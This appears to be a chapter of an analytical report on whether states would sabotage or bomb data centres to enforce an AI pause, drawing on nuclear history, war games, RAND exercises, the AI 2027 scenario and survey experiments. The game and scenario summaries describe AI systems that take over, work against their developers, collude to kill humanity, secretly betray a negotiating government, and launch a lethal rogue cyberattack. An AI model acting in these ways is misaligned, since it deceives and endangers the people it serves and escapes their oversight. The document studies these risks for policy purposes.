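The United States had a monopoly on atomic bombs and let it end without attacking the Soviet Union. This is some evidence against Burdette and Demelash's prediction that a state would be more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. However, the first atomic bombs could not have disarmed the Soviet Union quickly, and a leader who believed that AGI could quickly disarm a rival might choose differently.

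China was more vulnerable than the Soviet Union. After Kennedy's approach to Moscow failed in 1963, President Johnson's advisers again considered attacking China in September 1964, a month before its first nuclear test, and decided against an unprovoked American attack. A State Department study had argued that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power much, and that bombing would probably only delay the arsenal.

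After Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in March 1969, the Soviet Union considered attacking China. In August a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react to an attack on Chinese nuclear sites. China already had a small number of nuclear weapons. The United States made clear that it disapproved, and the Soviet Union and China opened talks that autumn.

Nuclear weapons have not deterred every attack on the countries that have them. In 1991 Iraq fired missiles towards Israel's nuclear centre at Dimona, although Israel was widely believed to have nuclear weapons. In June 2025 Ukrainian drones destroyed or damaged long-range bombers, including types that can carry nuclear weapons, at bases deep inside Russia. Neither Israel nor Russia responded with a nuclear attack.

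Iraq and Ukraine were already at war, so they had less to lose by attacking another target. The same was true of Iran when its drones hit the Gulf data centres. In a war over Taiwan, the United States and China might attack each other's data centres simply because they were useful to the enemy. Attacking them in peacetime to enforce a pause would be a much bigger step, and no state has done anything comparable to a major nuclear power.

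## War games, scenarios and survey experiments

To study steps that no state has taken, researchers can ask people to imagine them. In a war game, players make decisions for governments or companies over several turns, and other players or a facilitator determine what happens next. A written scenario describes a sequence of events that its writers consider plausible. In a survey experiment, researchers give randomly chosen groups slightly different descriptions of a crisis and compare their answers.

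War games are useful for finding options and misunderstandings that nobody had planned for, and writing a scenario requires explaining how each event would lead to the next. A survey experiment can isolate the effect of one detail, but it measures opinions, which may differ from what a government would do. None of these methods can establish how likely a war over AI is.

### Two games about a pause

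The AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, has run at least two games in which a government tries to bring about a pause. In "Plan A", an unusually worried and competent American government leads an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible. In "Optimal China", China's leaders are worried instead, and they consider American dominance as unacceptable as human extinction. Other players represent AI companies, safety campaigners and European governments, and act as they expect those groups would. One person plays the AI systems, whose goals may be friendly or hostile.

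The American pause succeeded easily, but the Chinese attempt failed and the AI systems took over. China could not win over economic partners such as Brazil, which was afraid to oppose the United States. During that game, conventional missile strikes on data centres destroyed much of the world's compute, which made Taiwan's chip factories more important. Suppose Taiwan adds 3 chips a month to a world stock of 100. If strikes leave only 20 chips, a month of Taiwanese production equals 15% of the stock instead of 3%. A strike meant to end one dispute could therefore make the dispute over Taiwan more dangerous.

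The two games probably ended differently because the proposers had different options if talks failed. The United States could return to a race it expected to win, so China gained from almost any deal that gave it a share of the benefits. China had little to offer an American government that was ahead and did not fear losing control of its AI. "Optimal China" also began only about nine months before superintelligence, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, thinks China could have played more aggressively.

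These are single games, and the participants played under a confidentiality rule, so the full order of moves is not public. "Plan A" also assumes the hardest step, that an American president wants to pause. There appears to be no larger published set of games about a government's pause, so nobody can say how often play would end in agreement, sabotage or war.

### The runner-up in Intelligence Rising

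Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about the race to build advanced AI. It typically has four teams, which represent governments, such as the United States and China, and leading AI companies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes patterns that facilitators noticed in 43 games over four years. It describes some outcomes as happening "often" but does not include a count of how the games ended.

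International agreements regularly emerge in these games, but so do doubts about whether they will hold. Governments that believe they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI", meaning AI that would change society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that the game's developers have grown more concerned about this.

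RAND's study of preventive attack reached the opposite conclusion, that a state is more likely to attack to keep its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. The difference may come partly from the war game format, because players who are losing near the end of an afternoon's game have little reason to save anything for later and don't face the real consequences of a nuclear war.

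Gruetzemacher and colleagues give another explanation for the attacks. If one country deploys such AI and no treaty protects the autonomy of the others, they may see the deployment as a threat to their existence and feel justified in attacking. This suggests that a pause agreement should also cover what happens when the pause ends. States might wait more patiently if they had a credible promise that whoever built superintelligence would leave them independent.

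The players also portray China as at least as diligent about safety as the United States, and when China wins the race, they have often reduced the safety risks as far as they can. The companies usually behave less responsibly than either government. These results reflect how the players imagine China and are weak evidence of what Chinese officials would do.

### RAND's exercises on a Chinese AGI project

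In RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, American officials and analysts play the president's most senior security advisers. Ten to sixteen people meet for two hours, with a facilitator playing the national security adviser. They discuss a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, recommend a response, and then receive worse or unexpected news. China's actions are scripted, so the exercises can show what Americans might recommend but not how Beijing would respond.

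*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario called "Two Moonshots". The scenario begins with intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company says it has crossed a threshold it regards as AGI and asks for government support.

Nobody in the script proposes a pause, but participants still disagreed over whether to compete or cooperate with China. Those who worried most about falling behind wanted to speed up American development or counter China's. Those who emphasised the danger to humanity were willing to give up some of the American advantage for an understanding with China. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive action, taken fast enough to bypass the government's normal procedures.

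As in the formal models, the response depended on what people believed about the technology. The exercises also showed that advisers with the same intelligence reports can hold opposite beliefs. A president would have to choose between them, possibly within weeks, and the government's response might depend on which advisers he had appointed.

RAND's European branch ran similar exercises with senior officials in three countries. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) found that the officials needed international cooperation, but that negotiations were too slow during the crisis. The officials also depended on whatever information the AI developer chose to share. Governments would face both problems if they began to negotiate a pause only after an alarming discovery.

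In 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had officials work through possible outcomes of an AI race with China in an exercise that included trade wars, real wars and the arrival of AGI, according to *Did America just lose the AI race to China?*. Soon afterwards he chose to restrict chip exports. This is some evidence that a government that has considered escalation up to war may still start by denying a rival technology, though it doesn't show that the exercise changed his mind.

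### How *AI 2027* gets from sabotage to a treaty

Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, with two endings, a race and a slowdown. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises while preparing it, but the scenario is their own reasoning about how events could unfold, not a result of those games.

In early 2027, Chinese spies steal the weights of the best American model. The American president responds with cyberattacks on China's leading AI company. The attacks do little damage, because China has moved much of its compute to a heavily protected site and cut it off from outside networks. Both countries then move military forces closer to Taiwan.

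By the summer, American officials are preparing plans to bomb Chinese data centres in case the United States starts to lose its lead. Some Chinese leaders want to act against Taiwan to cut off the American supply of chips. Chinese diplomats first suggest an arms control treaty, but the United States, which is ahead, shows little interest.

The endings diverge when researchers find evidence that the most advanced American AI is working against its developers. If the company continues anyway, the American and Chinese AI systems eventually arrange a peace that serves their own interests, and later kill humanity. In the other ending, the company returns to a safer model, and the government gives it the compute of its American competitors so that it can slow down without losing its lead. The two countries make a treaty in 2028, though the AI that helps China negotiate secretly betrays it. They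 enforce the treaty through chips that can run only approved AI.

Neither ending includes a war between the United States and China. Sabotage comes early and mostly fails, and the planned air strikes never happen. The authors also expect the weaker side to ask for a treaty first and the leader to refuse until it has its own reason to be afraid. This is plausible, and the game "Optimal China" ended in a similar refusal, but the same group produced the game and the scenario, so the game is not independent confirmation.

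The group also uses the scenario to start a simulation in which a facilitator helps players explore other outcomes (*A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*). Players who start by assuming that AI will improve itself extremely quickly will tend to find sanctions too slow.

### From sabotage to open force

Experiments on cyberattacks provide better evidence about one step on the escalation ladder. In *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (2019), Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider asked Americans how their country should respond to attacks that used different methods but had comparable effects. People were more reluctant to escalate after a cyberattack than after a conventional or nuclear one. Kreps and Schneider think the difference between cyberattacks and physical attacks may stop a conflict from escalating, much as a firebreak, a strip of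 cleared land, stops a fire from spreading.

If the same is true of AI, a state that disabled a holdout's data centre with malware would face less public demand for retaliation than one that bombed it. Iran's response to Stuxnet fits this pattern. It repaired the damage and did not openly attack the countries it blamed. But this difference also makes sabotage more tempting, and if the sabotage fails, the attacker has to decide whether to escalate to an air strike.

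*Cyber and Crisis Escalation* (Schneider, 2017) reviewed six strategic war games that American officials and military experts played between 2011 and 2016. In five of them, players launched cyberattacks only after conventional fighting had begun, because they feared escalation. Governments may therefore be slower to start sabotage than MAIM's supporters expect, even if the victims would respond mildly.

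In *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer used a game with 580 players to study cyberattacks on the systems that control nuclear weapons. Some teams had a secret way into the other side's systems, and some knew their own were vulnerable. Fear of being hacked did not lead players to use nuclear weapons immediately. The greater danger came from teams' overconfidence in their own cyber weapons, which encouraged them to plan more aggressive attacks on the rival's nuclear forces. Vulnerable teams also tended to give subordinates or machines the authority to launch.

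A state enforcing a pause might make the first of these mistakes if it believed it could both disable a rival's data centres and prevent retaliation. The target country might make the second by automating its defences in response to sabotage, which would make an accidental war more likely.

The firebreak does not always hold, especially once people die. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of "Robot Insurgency", another RAND scenario, which begins with a cyberattack of unknown origin that kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Participants said that if China was responsible, the attack was an act of war and the United States should move to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted rapid cooperation with China to keep the AI from spreading. They thought it would be very difficult to do both.

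In the second turn, a week later, the participants learned that a rogue AI was responsible. A government that had already mobilised against China would have damaged its chances of cooperation. An attack meant to enforce a pause could also be misattributed. If secret sabotage made a training run fail, the victim might blame an accident, its own AI or the wrong country. Secrecy would help the attacker avoid retaliation, but the victim would not know that it could prevent further attacks by stopping its training.

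Only 17 of the 50 participants across the four runs were current or former government officials, and seven of those had held the most senior positions. The rest were analysts, including nine junior ones in the third run.

### What the public might support

No published poll or expert survey appears to have measured support for using sanctions or force to make another country join an AI pause. In the September poll, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, but they were not asked what they would risk to slow it down in China.

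The closest substitute is probably a pair of survey experiments about nuclear weapons. For *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace* (2013), Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks asked British and American adults to imagine a country that would have its first nuclear bomb within six months. They varied details such as whether the country was a democracy, and asked whether people would support an attack on its nuclear sites. In both Britain and the United States, support was more than ten percentage points lower when the target was a democracy.

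Fuhrmann and Kreps found a similar pattern in the historical record. Americans would therefore probably be more willing to attack a data centre in an autocratic holdout than in a democratic one. But the imaginary country did not yet have nuclear weapons, and people might answer very differently if told that China could retaliate against American cities. They might also fear a bomb more than a training run.

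### How the design affects the outcome

Players' instructions can decide much of what happens in a war game. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) describes a game about a crisis between the United States and China in which the president tells American players to protect service members, limit damage to an aircraft carrier group and avoid escalation. If they act cautiously, it may be only because they were told to. A game about an AI pause would produce more attacks if players had orders to stop a country that refused to pause by any means necessary.

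War on the Rocks describes a useful series of war games with AI models as players. In the first, two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, confronted each other over a disputed border and avoided war. They avoided it again after the designers gave Red more tactical nuclear weapons. The players had chosen their own aims in both versions, so for a third the designers told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms. Such an order rules out the most peaceful option, which is to leave the dispute unresolved.

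The rules can also encourage conflict. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019), which describes an earlier AI game, explains that players compete for limited talent partly because this creates tension and makes them look for creative solutions. This is reasonable for teaching, but it means the amount of conflict in the game is poor evidence of how much to expect in reality. In a game by Contrary Research, based on *AI 2027*, players learn at the start that the world is heading towards theft of model weights, cyber retaliation and plans to bomb data centres. They can change this course, but they already have these options in mind.

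Running only a few games is a separate problem. If the chance of an attack in each game is p, the chance of seeing no attack in n games is (1 − p)ⁿ. The table shows the largest p that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing none.

| Games played, none with an attack | Highest plausible attack rate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 6 | 39% |
| 43 | 7% |

Six peaceful games would therefore be compatible with an attack rate of more than one in three. Even 43 peaceful games would show only how often people attack in that particular game. The games would also have to be independent runs of the same design, but RAND adjusted "Robot Insurgency" slightly as it went along.

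RAND has since run larger sets of exercises. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) used ten exercises with 119 participants to study an AI-generated virus. But even a game run only once or twice can be useful because, as War on the Rocks points out, how and why players reach their decisions matters as well as the decisions themselves. The RAND exercises on China were run so few times that the participants' arguments are probably more useful than their final recommendations.

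An experiment could also test whether China would respond less harshly to a demand to pause if the United States had already stopped. Organisers would run the same crisis many times, changing only that detail. With 100 games of each version, they would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 20 percentage points in how often China retaliated. Senior officials would not have time for 200 games, but AI models could play them. CSIS's *Red Kraken*, a 2026 cyber exercise with members of Congress, used an AI agent trained to imitate Beijing, and CSIS considers it effective. But such an agent's answers about a pause would be hard to check, because Beijing has never had to respond to one.
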